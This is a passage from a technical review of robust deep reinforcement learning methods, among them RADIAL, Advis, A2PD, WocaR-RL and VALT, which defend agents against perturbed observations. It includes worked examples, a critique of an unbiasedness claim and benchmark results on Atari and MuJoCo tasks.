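adversarial loss = Σ over y of d(y) · max( 0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + ½ d(y) )

Q_high and Q_low are the upper and lower limits on Q, and d(y) is how far Q(s, y) is below Q(s, a) without an attack, or zero if it is not below. Suppose the agent chose "up", with Q = 10 and a lower limit of 8. The action "down" has Q = 6 and an upper limit of 8.5, so it adds 4 × (0.5 + 2) = 10 to the loss. The action "left" has Q = 9.8 and an upper limit of 11.6, so its range overlaps the range for "up" much more, but it adds only 0.2 × (3.6 + 0.1) = 0.74. The loss gives "left" little weight because an attack that makes the agent go left would do little harm.

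SA-DQN instead requires the same margin between the best action and the others in every state. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this forces the network to exaggerate small differences between actions. They found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q values during one episode of Freeway, which is limited evidence.

On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN both trained with ε = 1/255, but under a stronger PGD attack at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 23,820 and SA-DQN 3,350. On the simulated robots, Oikarinen and colleagues used an attack that pushes the action as far as possible from its usual value. At the standard Hopper budget, RADIAL's return was 3,252 and SA-PPO's was 3,165, a difference smaller than the standard error. RADIAL did better on Walker2d (4,475 against 3,264 at ε = 0.075) and slightly worse on HalfCheetah (4,009 against 4,173 at 0.15). This attack doesn't take later steps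 into account, so these results don't show how well RADIAL performs against a learned attacker.

The bounds also cover only changes of at most ε per coordinate. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) changed the brightness and contrast of game images, rotated them, and added compression artefacts. Such changes can alter many pixels by far more than 1/255 while leaving the picture easy to recognise. Ordinary agents withstood them better than agents trained with the SA regulariser or RADIAL.

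### Protecting one step at a time

Neither method estimates what happens after an attack succeeds. The theorem behind the SA regulariser covers the whole episode, but only through one large constant that is the same in every state. The penalty therefore treats a small change in the policy's output the same way whether that change would be harmless or disastrous in the current state.

RADIAL uses the advantage, which includes later rewards, but estimates it from trajectories without an attacker. In Nakanishi and colleagues' example of the two bridges, crossing the short, narrow bridge has a high advantage because the agent gets across safely in clear weather. RADIAL then makes the agent choose that bridge more reliably under attack, but its loss doesn't account for the attacks the agent will face on the bridge.

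WocaR-RL fills this gap with its worst-case critic. Advis (adversarial importance sampling) tries to do so without another network.

### Advis: reweighting ordinary trajectories

Importance sampling uses data collected by one policy to estimate how another would perform. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability and gets a return of 10 for left and 2 for right. An attack would lower the probability of going left to 0.2 and raise that of going right to 0.8. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by the action's probability under attack divided by its original probability, which is 0.4 for left and 1.6 for right. The average of these weighted returns, ½(0.4 × 10 + 1.6 × 2) = 3.6, is the expected return under attack, calculated without running the attack.

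Advis applies this to whole trajectories. It takes RADIAL's worst-case probabilities π_wc and multiplies the ratios along the trajectory:

ρₜ = product over k = 0, …, t of π_wc(aₖ | sₖ) / π_old(aₖ | sₖ)

Here π_old is the policy that collected the data. In its basic form, the estimated return under attack is the average over N trajectories of the final weight times the return R:

Ĵ = (1/N) Σ ρ(τ) R(τ)

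If several bad actions in a row lead to a fall, each one raises the weight of that trajectory, so the estimate can capture damage that builds up over several steps, which the SA regulariser and RADIAL can't. PPO uses the same trajectories for its ordinary loss, so Advis needs no extra environment steps or networks.

Training minimises the PPO loss plus a weighted robustness loss. Andam and colleagues propose three versions, where J is the return without attack:

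| Version | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −Ĵ | raises the estimated return under attack |
| Squared difference | (J − Ĵ)² | makes the two returns similar |
| Loss of return | max(0, J − Ĵ) | acts only when the estimated attack lowers the return |

The last two are zero for an agent that gets no reward with or without an attack, so the PPO loss has to keep the agent doing its task.

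Reweighting can only give more weight to events that occurred in the recorded trajectories. If a skilled agent never falls in a batch, no set of weights can show how much reward a fall would lose. Collecting data under attack avoids this limit, because a learned attacker pushes the agent into those states and the trajectories record what happens there.

### Why the weights need short windows

A product of many ratios quickly becomes extremely small or large, even if each ratio is close to 1.

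| Steps | Every ratio is 0.8 | Every ratio is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 0.0000000002 | 4.9 billion |

In a basic average over 1,000-step Hopper episodes, most trajectories have weights near zero and a few determine the estimate, so it varies widely from batch to batch. Loose bounds make this worse. With the worst-case ratios for a good action in the invented network, the weight after three steps is 0.05 with exact bounds and 0.0001 with IBP.

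Andam and colleagues reduce the problem partly by computing the weights over short windows of consecutive steps, so fewer ratios enter each product. The short windows also limit how far ahead the method can account for damage. In one variant, each window starts with the weight accumulated in the previous one, though the gradient still passes only through the current window.

The perturbation budget ε also starts at zero and rises gradually, reaching its full value after 75% of training. At ε = 0, the worst-case policy is the current policy, so the ratios start near 1. By the time ε is large, the agent should have become less sensitive to changes in its observations, which keeps the ratios from moving far from 1.

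Better estimators also help. Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions can't affect an earlier reward. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. Suppose two trajectories have returns of 100 and 20 and weights of 0.001 and 0.003. The basic estimate is (0.1 + 0.06)/2 = 0.08, far below both returns. WIS gives 0.16/0.004 = 40. Weighted per-decision importance sampling (WPDIS) combines both ideas by normalising the weights separately at each step.

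In the ablations, Andam and colleagues trained agents with each of the three estimators and attacked them with many learned attackers. The two weighted estimators generally produced more robust agents than PDIS, especially against the most damaging attackers, and WPDIS had the lowest variance. None of the three losses was best on every task. These experiments varied only the estimator and the loss, so they don't measure how much of the benefit comes from the windows or the gradual increase of ε.

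### Testing the claim of unbiasedness

Andam and colleagues describe their estimators of worst-case performance as "unbiased (or consistent)". An unbiased estimator is correct on average, and a consistent one approaches the correct value as the data grows. Both properties are standard results for importance sampling, but they require the target policy's action probabilities to add up to 1 in every state. RADIAL picks its worst-case values separately for each action, so they may not add up to 1.

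A single decision among three actions shows this. Without an attack, each action has a probability of one third. An attack can move any of these probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.5. These limits arise when the attacker can shift each of the three network outputs up or down by the same fixed amount. The good action has a return of 12, and the two bad ones each have a return of 6.

| | Good action | Bad action | Bad action | Total |
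|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attack | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Strongest possible attack | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| RADIAL's worst-case values | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The return is 8 without an attack and 7.2 under the strongest one. Basic importance sampling with the worst-case values gives 0.2 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.4, and more data would not correct this overestimate. The estimated return under attack is higher than the return without one, so the third loss, max(0, J − Ĵ), is zero and provides no training signal. Andam and colleagues say that exploration can cause such cases early in training, but the missing normalisation can cause them too.

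The error grows with the length of the window. If every trajectory had a return of 1 whatever the agent did, an attack could not change the return, but with a total of 1.2 at each step, the basic estimate would be about 6.2 after ten steps. With two good actions and one bad one, the total would be 0.9 and the estimate would shrink to about 0.35.

Gaussian policies have the same problem. Suppose the limits let the mean move by one standard deviation either way. The area under the worst-case curve is then about 1.27 if the good actions are within one standard deviation of the usual mean, and about 0.84 if they are further away.

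WIS removes the most obvious error because it divides by the total weight. In the example with a constant return, it always gives 1. In the example with three actions, it gives 8.4/1.2 = 7.0, which is close to the correct 7.2 but lower than any attack could push the return. With more data, it therefore converges to a different quantity from the worst-case return. PPO also estimates advantages from what happened later in the same trajectory, so the same action in the same state can count as good in one trajectory and bad in another. When that happens, π_wc is not a fixed policy.

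Advis's estimate Ĵ is therefore not unbiased in general, nor is it consistent for the worst-case return. Advis can still be useful for training, since a biased estimate can push the agent in the right direction. In Andam and colleagues' own tests, it had the highest return under the strongest attack on all three main tasks. But Ĵ should not be used to measure robustness, and the weighted estimators are the safer choice for reasons beyond variance.

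### A2PD: copying a teacher without computing bounds

*Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Ong and colleagues, 2020) introduces A2PD, a method for games with a small set of actions. It trains an ordinary agent, the teacher, and then trains a second network, the student, to copy the teacher's decisions robustly, without using attacks or output bounds. Copying a trained policy this way is called policy distillation.

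The student learns from 100,000 recorded observations and the teacher's outputs for them. Let p be the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. The loss is

loss = −p^η · H + β · ‖gradient of (−p^η · H) with respect to the observation‖

H is the entropy of the student's probabilities for the other actions, rescaled to add up to 1. It is highest when those probabilities are equal. Suppose there are four actions and p = 0.7. If the other three have probability 0.1 each, the gap between the teacher's action and the next most probable one is 0.6. If one of them has all the remaining 0.3, the gap is only 0.4. The first term therefore favours a high p and an even spread over the other actions. The second term discourages rapid changes in the loss as the observation changes.

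The argument for robustness treats the network as linear near each observation. Under this first-order approximation, a large lead and a small gradient guarantee that no small perturbation changes the action. Real networks are not linear, and Qu and colleagues assume that the resulting errors cancel out. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than one from convex relaxation, which holds for the real network.

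A2PD did well in tests on five Atari games. On BankHeist, the student scored 1,617 without attack and 1,606 under 50-step PGD at ε = 3/255. On Pong, the same attack lowered its score from 20.7 to 17.1. The student did worse on RoadRunner, scoring 29,252 even without attack, while SA-DQN scored 44,638. All the attacks used gradients, and A2PD trains the student to have small gradients, so it may have made harmful perturbations harder to find without removing them. Attackers that learn by trial and error would be a better test, but Qu and colleagues did not use any.

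They report that A2PD needs only 27% of the training time of adversarial training with 20-step PGD. This compares the average time for one pass over the recorded data:

| Student training | Seconds per pass | A2PD's time as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A2PD | 18.4 | – |
| 4-step PGD | 26.0 | 71% |
| 10-step PGD | 41.1 | 45% |
| 20-step PGD | 68.1 | 27% |

The figure leaves out the teacher, which took 12 to 40 hours to train. Training the student for the maximum of 1,000 passes takes about 5 hours with A2PD and 19 hours with 20-step PGD. With the teacher included, A2PD takes 55% to 77% as long as PGD. If training stops early, as the procedure allows, the saving is smaller still. The comparison also covers only gradient attacks on recorded data, so it doesn't measure the environment steps that a learned attacker would need. A2PD is most attractive when a good ordinary agent already exists and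 only needs to be made robust.

### Choosing the settings

| Setting | SA regulariser | RADIAL | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to find the limits | convex relaxation or gradient search | usually IBP | convex relaxation |
| Weight of the robust part | 0.003 to 1 for PPO | 0.5 for PPO, 0.2 for DQN | 0.01 to 1.5 |
| Other choices | margin c for DQN | size of the margin for DQN | estimator, loss, window, discounting |

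These weights come from the developers' own experiments and do not carry over between algorithms. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 3 on two simple tasks but from 30 to 1,000 on the walking robots. Advis has the most settings to tune. Its published grid contains 135 combinations of learning rates, weights and ways of handling returns and windows, compared with 24 for the SA regulariser, and the 135 do not include the choice of estimator and loss. The extra tuning offsets some of the time Advis saves in each run.

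All three methods benefit from learning the task before the robust loss reaches full strength. Oikarinen and colleagues trained the robots with the ordinary loss for the first million steps, then with RADIAL for about three million while ε grew from almost zero. Their DQN agents started from fully trained ordinary agents, and ε reached its final value after 4 million of the 4.5 million additional steps.

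A tighter bound is not always worth its extra computation. With RADIAL-DQN, IBP, the looser method, worked about as well as CROWN-IBP on BankHeist and better on RoadRunner, where it scored 44,495 without an attack, compared with 35,240 for CROWN-IBP. But a loose method that works on an easy task may fail completely on a harder one. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DQN with IBP, it reached the maximum score of 21 on Pong but scored 0 on BankHeist even without an attack, while SA-DQN trained with tighter bounds scored about 1,240 on BankHeist.

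### Recognising an over-cautious policy

If the bounds are too loose, the loss penalizes the agent for attacks that cannot happen. The easiest way to lower the loss is then for the agent to respond less to its observations, even when the task requires a response. The first sign of this is a low return when there is no attack.

A return that stays the same at every attack strength is another warning sign, because a policy can be guaranteed to keep its actions under attack even when those actions are poor. On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN trained with the upper-bound loss scored 21.75 both without attack and under PGD at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. All of its decisions were guaranteed at 1/255. The version trained with the overlap loss had slightly fewer guaranteed decisions but scored higher in every test, with 33.2 without attack and 29.1 at 5/255.

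An excessive margin produces the same pattern with tight or loose limits. Oikarinen and colleagues varied the factor of ½ in RADIAL-DQN's loss and measured scores without attack and under PGD at 5/255:

| Factor | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,348 / 1,114 | 20,385 / 11,220 |
| 0.5 | 1,350 / 1,183 | 44,495 / 23,820 |
| 0.75 | 896 / 896 | 4,870 / 4,870 |

They think that the strictest requirement made the policy collapse to a simple one with a lower reward.

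The evidence is less clear on continuous tasks. In Andam and colleagues' tests without attack, Advis had a return of 2,600 on Hopper, compared with 3,555 for the SA regulariser and 3,487 for RADIAL. On Walker2d, the returns were 4,627 for Advis, 6,129 for the SA regulariser and 3,114 for RADIAL. Loose bounds could explain the low returns, but so could a large weight on the robust loss or a gait that is slower because it is safer.

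An engineer can tell these causes apart by running a strong gradient search on the same states the bounds cover. The largest possible change in the action lies between the change the search finds and the change the bounds allow. In the example network, a good search would find a change of 0.2, while IBP allows 0.4 and the straight-line bounds allow 0.25. A gap as wide as IBP's is a reason to try a tighter method or increase ε more slowly. If the gap is small and the return without attack is still low, loose bounds are not the cause, and the weight of the robust loss or the budget is probably too large.

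## Learning a worst-case value without an attacker

Bounds on a policy's output show which actions an attacker could cause at one step, but not how much reward the agent would later lose as a result. ATLA's attacker learns this by running its own episodes. Other methods use steps the agent has already taken to estimate this loss, usually with a critic that assumes the attack will continue at every later step.

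### The worst-attack Bellman equation

WocaR-RL, by Liang and colleagues, starts from the set of actions that an attacker could make the agent take in state s:

A_adv(s) = { π(s̃) : ‖s̃ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

As with PA-AD, finding the worst observation is equivalent to finding the worst action in this set. The derivation assumes a policy that always takes the same action at the same observation. The worst-case value of taking action a in state s then satisfies

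Q_w(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′) ]

An ordinary critic uses the action the agent would normally take in s′. This one uses the worst action an attacker could cause there.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where it would normally take an action worth 10, but an attack could make it take one worth 2. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while the worst-attack target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The program can calculate the second target from only the recorded step and the policy network, without carrying out the attack.

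Repeating the calculation in every state carries the effect of later attacks back to earlier decisions. In the earlier example of an attacker that plans ahead, an ordinary critic assigns a value of 10 to going left, while a worst-attack critic assigns it 0. Both assign 4 to going right.

Zhang and colleagues had already written a Bellman equation for the worst case, with a minimum over false observations. Solving it requires the transition probabilities, because the minimum is outside the average over next states. Moving the minimum inside the average, to the next state, makes it possible to learn the worst-case value from recorded steps.

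### Why repeated updates converge

If two estimates of Q_w differ by at most d for every state and action, their minimums over the same set of actions also differ by at most d. The second estimate is at most d higher than the first at the action that minimises the first, so its minimum is at most d above the first's minimum. The same argument holds with the two estimates swapped.

Applying the right side of the equation to both estimates adds the same reward to each and multiplies their difference by γ, so after one update they differ by at most γd. A difference of 10 falls below 1 within 22 updates when γ = 0.9 and within 230 updates when γ = 0.99.

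Every starting estimate therefore converges to the same solution, which must be the policy's value under an optimal attacker because that value satisfies the equation. Liang and colleagues state this as a theorem about the "worst-attack Bellman operator", the rule that turns one estimate into the next.

### From the exact value to a lower bound

Computing A_adv exactly is hard when the policy is a neural network. For continuous actions, WocaR-RL can use convex relaxation to find a lower and an upper limit for each action dimension, and then treat every action within those limits as possible. These include every action an attacker could cause, but often others as well.

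Loose limits are one reason for this. The box can be too large even when each limit is exact, because it limits each dimension separately. For example, if one torque equals x and another equals −x, an attacker who can move x between −0.1 and 0.1 can never make both torques 0.1, but the box includes that combination.

For a small set of actions, the program keeps each action whose highest possible Q value is above the lowest possible Q value of every other action. Suppose the Q value is between 8 and 11 for "up", between 5 and 8.5 for "down", and between 4 and 7 for "left". The program keeps "up" and "down" but drops "left", whose highest value (7) is below the lowest value for "up" (8).

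Adding actions to the set can lower the minimum but cannot raise it. If the box in the first example also contained an action with value −3 that no attack can cause, the target would fall from 2.8 to 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.7. Solving the equation with the larger set therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case value.

If the extra actions lower the minimum by at most δ in each state, the errors can accumulate and make the bound too low by up to γδ/(1−γ), which is 99δ at γ = 0.99. Loose limits can therefore make the whole task look more dangerous than it is, and training may produce an over-cautious agent.

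### Why the trained critic gives no guarantee

The lower bound applies to the exact solution of the equation. WocaR-RL trains a neural network to approximate that solution by minimising the average squared difference between the network's output and the targets. The errors can go in either direction, so the output may be above the true worst-case value.

For continuous actions, the program searches for the minimum with 50 gradient steps. If the search stops at an action worth 5 when the worst one is worth 2, the target becomes 5.5 instead of 2.8. The target can also be too low, because the search often evaluates actions that the agent has never tried in that state and tends to select those whose value the network underestimates. The policy also keeps changing, so the critic is always learning about a slightly outdated set of actions.

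The paper is also unclear about how the method finds limits on the policy's output. The main text and pseudocode use guaranteed limits, but the appendix on the robot experiments says that PGD finds them. PGD finds only some of the actions an attacker could cause, so the set of actions considered could be too small and the resulting worst-case value too high.

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect learned attacker makes a policy look more robust than it is, while their own estimate is a lower bound. The lower bound holds for the exact equation but not for the trained network. On Walker2d and Ant, the critic's estimates followed roughly the same trend during training as the return under PA-AD, but on a different scale because the program normalises rewards to stabilise learning. The estimates may be useful for comparing saved versions of an agent, but they do not guarantee a minimum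 return.

### How WocaR-RL changes the policy

In the PPO version, the worst-attack critic changes the advantage, which becomes

A + κ_wst · Q_w(s, a)

Suppose one action has an advantage of 1 and a worst-case value of 2, while another has an advantage of −1 and a worst-case value of 6. If the worst-case value is weighted by κ_wst = 0.8 and added to the advantage, the first action scores 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and the second scores −1 + 4.8 = 3.8. Training favours the second action, although the agent would earn less from it without an attack.

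The weight starts at zero and rises to 0.8 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and to 0.5 on Ant. Liang and colleagues tried 40 values between 0 and 1 on the first three tasks and found that, as expected, larger weights raised the worst-case return and lowered the natural return. Their pseudocode minimises the PPO objective but omits the necessary minus sign, which Andam and colleagues include in their description of the method.

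The DQN version has an ordinary Q network, a worst-attack critic and a third network that chooses the actions. The third network learns from a mixture of the other two:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of [ (1−κ) · Q(s′, a′) + κ · Q_w(s′, a′) ]

The published formula has κ and 1−κ the other way round, probably by mistake. Training keeps κ at zero for the first 2 million steps and then raises it to 0.5, so the formula as printed would make the agent learn entirely from worst-case values at the start.

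WocaR-RL also uses the SA regulariser, which shrinks A_adv and so raises the worst-case value, but multiplies it by a weight for each state:

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The weight is large when a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. In Pong, a state with the ball close to the agent's paddle gets a high weight. PPO has no ordinary Q network, so its version of the weight uses V(s) minus the lowest worst-attack value of any action.

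### What WocaR-RL achieved

Liang and colleagues tested each agent without attack and under five attacks, including Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. Each cell below gives the return without attack, followed by the lowest average return under any attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
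| RADIAL | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

In the paper's main example, Walker2d, WocaR-RL had a return of 2,722 under PA-AD, 21% higher than PA-ATLA's 2,248. WocaR-RL trained for 2 million steps and PA-ATLA's agent for 5 million. When PA-ATLA's agent also stopped at 2 million, its return under PA-AD was 1,987.

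WocaR-RL's advantage on Ant is less certain. Its worst return was 178 points higher than PA-ATLA's, but the standard deviations between episodes were 163 and 364. Some of WocaR-RL's advantage over SA-PPO could come from memory. According to the appendix, the WocaR-RL agent had an LSTM, while the SA-PPO scores match those that Zhang and colleagues had published for a plain network. PA-ATLA's agent also had memory, so the comparison with PA-ATLA does not have this problem. Later tests by other groups gave mixed results.

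On Atari games, WocaR-RL's advantage was clearest under a learned attacker. With PGD at ε = 3/255 on RoadRunner, WocaR-DQN scored 38,720 and RADIAL-DQN 38,576. Under PA-AD, the learned attacker, with the same budget, WocaR-DQN scored 8,239, SA-DQN 5,516 and RADIAL-DQN 1,290. On BankHeist under PA-AD, WocaR-DQN scored 754, SA-DQN 489 and RADIAL-DQN 508. These results fit the argument that limits on single actions miss damage that develops over many steps. But WocaR-DQN's RoadRunner score was still about four fifths lower under PA-AD than under PGD, so an agent trained with a worst-case critic can still have serious weaknesses.

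In the ablations, removing the state weights made the HalfCheetah agent less robust, and adding them to SA-PPO made SA-PPO more robust. Removing the whole regulariser also reduced robustness on Hopper, but the method still did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA, which kept their regularisers. So the worst-attack critic seems to provide most of the benefit on Hopper.

### VALT: one critic for the agent and the attacker

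WocaR-RL's equation can use old data, so it should suit off-policy algorithms. The DQN version works with a replay buffer, but when Nakanishi and colleagues adapted WocaR-RL to SAC, its results were inconsistent across the four robot tasks. Their own SAC method, VALT (virtual alternative training), derives the attack from the agent's critic.

The derivation first makes the attacker less extreme. Instead of always choosing the worst allowed observation, the attacker chooses a probability distribution ν over false observations and pays a cost for moving away from a fixed distribution p. In practice, p is uniform over all observations within the budget. The attacker minimises

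J(ν, π) + α · D(ν ‖ p)

where D is a measure of the difference between the distributions and α sets how much this difference costs. SAC's bonus for random actions also appears in the full derivation, but it doesn't change the argument.

Now compare the agent's critic Q(s, a) with a critic for the attacker, Q_att(s, s̃), which predicts the attacker's reward for showing s̃ in state s. The attacker's reward is −r. Both learners experience the same next states, and a false observation matters only through the action it causes. Therefore

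Q_att(s, s̃) = −E[ Q(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(· | s̃)

Substituting this into the attacker's Bellman equation turns the maximum into a minimum and reverses every sign, which gives the agent's equation. A separate critic for the attacker would only learn the same values with the opposite sign.

This works only if the agent's critic already accounts for continuing attacks. An ordinary SAC critic predicts the return without later attacks, so reversing its sign gives the value of only a single attack. VALT therefore trains the critic on next actions that the agent chooses from falsified observations.

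### How softening changes the target

If D is the KL divergence, the best attack has a simple formula:

ν(s̃ | s) = p(s̃ | s) · exp(−V(s, s̃)/α) / Z

V(s, s̃) is the value of being in state s when the agent sees s̃, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two false observations are possible, and they lead to actions worth 10 and 2.

| α | Chance of showing the worse observation | Average value | Average value plus the attacker's cost |
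|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 99.97% | 2.00 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 88% | 2.95 | 4.27 |
| 40 | 55% | 5.60 | 5.80 |

A small α gives almost the same attack as the strict minimum, while a large α gives nearly random noise. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the strict worst-case target is 2.8. At α = 4, the softened target is 4.84 with the penalty included, as in the derivation, and 3.66 without it, as in the published training procedure. Either way, the softened value can't be below the strict worst-case value, so unlike WocaR-RL's exact solution, it is not a lower bound.

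Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates converge to a single value in both forms of the method they use. They also suggest that softening makes training more stable than having two learners compete, each looking for a perfect response.

The earlier corridor game supports this to some extent. Suppose both players prefer the better corridor without always choosing it, with the same softness α. An agent that starts by always going left has a preference x of 1. With α = 1.2, x becomes −0.51, 0.32 and −0.22 in the next three rounds and shrinks toward the stable solution at 0. With α = 0.5, x keeps switching between about −0.96 and 0.96. Softening therefore stops the cycling only if it is strong enough, but stronger softening also weakens the attack the agent trains against.

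### The SOFT and EPS variants

Computing the best attack exactly requires comparing all possible false observations, which is impractical for a robot. VALT-SOFT instead trains a neural network to produce perturbations similar to the best attack's. This network is still an attacker that must be trained, but it learns from the replay buffer and the agent's critic, without collecting experience of its own. Resetting the network occasionally gave slightly more stable results, possibly because a network that keeps its old weights can get stuck exploiting one weakness.

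VALT-EPS uses a different measure D. Under this measure, the best attack puts a large share of the probability on the worst observation and spreads the rest almost evenly. The program finds the worst observation with two steps of PGD from a random start. In the example above, if half the probability goes to the worst observation and the other half is spread uniformly, the value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4. VALT-EPS needs no extra network, but it must compute attack gradients during training.

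Both variants follow the same basic procedure:

```
repeat for every environment step:
    take action a in state s, based on the true or a false observation
    store (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer

    draw a batch of old steps from the buffer

    critic:  falsify s′ and draw action a′ from π at the result
             move Q(s, a) toward r + γ Q(s′, a′)

    agent:   falsify s and draw a new action from π at the result
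             change π to raise Q(s, new action)

    SOFT:    change the attack network to lower Q(s, new action)
```

This outline omits SAC's entropy bonus and second critic, and the optional SA regulariser. The critic receives true states, while the policy receives falsified observations. Training therefore requires access to the true state, but the finished agent doesn't, because it runs only the policy.

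VALT and WocaR-RL also make different errors in estimating the worst case. WocaR-RL's box can include actions that no attack could cause. VALT avoids this error because it always passes a false observation through the actual policy, but its network or PGD search can miss a harmful observation.

### Old data and a changing agent

The convergence proofs assume that the value of every state-action pair gets updated. In practice, the replay buffer contains only states that earlier versions of the agent reached. If few attacks during data collection made the robot stumble, the critic has little evidence about how well the robot can recover from a stumble.

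VALT can falsify observations while the agent collects data, without adding any steps. VALT-SOFT uses its attack network for this, while VALT-EPS uses uniform noise because running PGD at every step would take too long. VALT-EPS therefore collects the data in its buffer under a weaker attack than the one it uses to train the critic and policy.

The best share of falsified observations during data collection depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues used only falsified observations. When they did the same with VALT-SOFT on Ant, the agent became too pessimistic and training broke down. An even mix of true and falsified observations generally worked well. This reduces the mismatch between the stored data and the current agent, but they still list that mismatch as an unsolved problem.

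### VALT's results

The main comparison includes ordinary SAC, Robust-SAC (SAC with the SA regulariser) and SAC-PPO, the co-training baseline with a SAC agent and a PPO attacker. The second column gives the steps for every method except SAC-PPO, which used 5 million more (10 million on Ant). Each result lists the return without attack, then the lowest average return under any of about nine kinds of attack.

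| Task | Steps | SAC | Robust-SAC | SAC-PPO | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1M | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper | 0.5M | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 1.5M | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 3M | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

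VALT's advantage is largest on HalfCheetah and Ant. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS's worst return was more than double Robust-SAC's, but without an attack it earned 45% less than ordinary SAC. On Ant, VALT-SOFT had the best result among the SAC-based methods, but its standard deviation between episodes was about 1,300. Robust-PPO, which is PPO with the SA regulariser, had a better worst return on Ant, 3,196, but needed 10 million steps.

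Robust-SAC had the highest worst return on Walker2d, but it led VALT-SOFT by only 199 points, with standard deviations of 808 and 1,567. It led VALT-EPS by much more. The VALT agents used the SA regulariser on the other three tasks but not on Walker2d. An engineer working on a task like Walker2d has good reason to try the regulariser alone first.

SAC-PPO had a lower worst return than Robust-SAC on every task except Hopper, despite using millions more steps. A learned attacker with its own experience is therefore not necessarily better to train against. However, SAC-PPO was a new combination, and more careful tuning might have improved it.

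PGD through the agent's critic was the most damaging attack in four of the eight tests of VALT agents, but in none of the four tests of ordinary SAC. VALT's critic accounts for future attacks, so its gradient may help PGD find attacks with longer-term effects. This can be only part of the explanation, because PGD was also the most damaging attack in two of the four tests of Robust-SAC, whose critic does not assume future attacks. The trained attackers were not optimal in the tests where PGD, a simpler attack, did more damage, so the true worst-case returns are probably lower than those in the table.

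### Choosing the base algorithm first

On Hopper, switching the base algorithm from PPO to SAC helped more than any of the PPO-based defences tested, and it took fewer steps. Ordinary SAC, with no defence, had a worst return of 2,979 after 0.5 million steps. The PPO-based defences (Robust-PPO, ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL) had worst returns between 1,020 and 1,806 after 2 to 10 million steps.

All five SAC-based methods had worst returns between 2,947 and 3,212 on Hopper, so the defences made little difference there. Unprotected SAC was not robust on the other tasks, where its worst returns under attack were −51, 337 and −1,953.

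SAC's reward for random behaviour may partly explain its good result. An agent that often takes slightly wrong actions during training has to learn to recover from them. Nakanishi and colleagues cite Eysenbach and Levine, who proved in 2022 that this kind of training protects against some changes in dynamics and rewards. The proof does not directly cover false observations, although their effect on the agent can resemble a change in dynamics.

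The entropy target makes this explanation more plausible for Hopper. SAC adjusts its bonus to keep the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, near this target. On the other tasks, the researchers used the common default of minus the number of action dimensions, but on Hopper they chose 0.2 instead of −3. Hopper has three torques, so this change makes the random variation in each one about three times as wide. The SAC networks also had two layers of 256 units, while PPO networks usually have layers of 64. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the entropy target and the network size rather than from SAC itself.

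An engineer with a new task can check this by training an ordinary off-policy agent and attacking it, which takes fewer environment steps than any of the PPO-based defences. The result shows how much robustness a defence still needs to add. The PPO-based methods remain useful when PPO is the better choice for other reasons, for example because the simulator is very fast.

### Adversarial counterfactual error

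*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) starts from the agent's uncertainty about its true state. WocaR-RL and VALT start from a known state and consider the observations an attacker could show the agent. A deployed agent sees only the observation and has to consider which true states could have produced it.

Suppose a robot observes its position as 0.50 and the attacker's budget is 0.10. Its true position could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. If a step forward is safe from 0.50 but leads over an edge from 0.42, the robot may do better to wait. The likelihood of each position depends on how often the attacker's policy would make the robot observe 0.50 from there.

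The adversarial counterfactual error, or ACoE, is

V − U

where V is the policy's return without an attacker and U is the return of the same policy with one. A low error alone does not make a good agent. A policy with returns of 100 without attack and 60 under attack has an error of 40, while one that always earns 10 has an error of 0. Training therefore also has to reward a high return.

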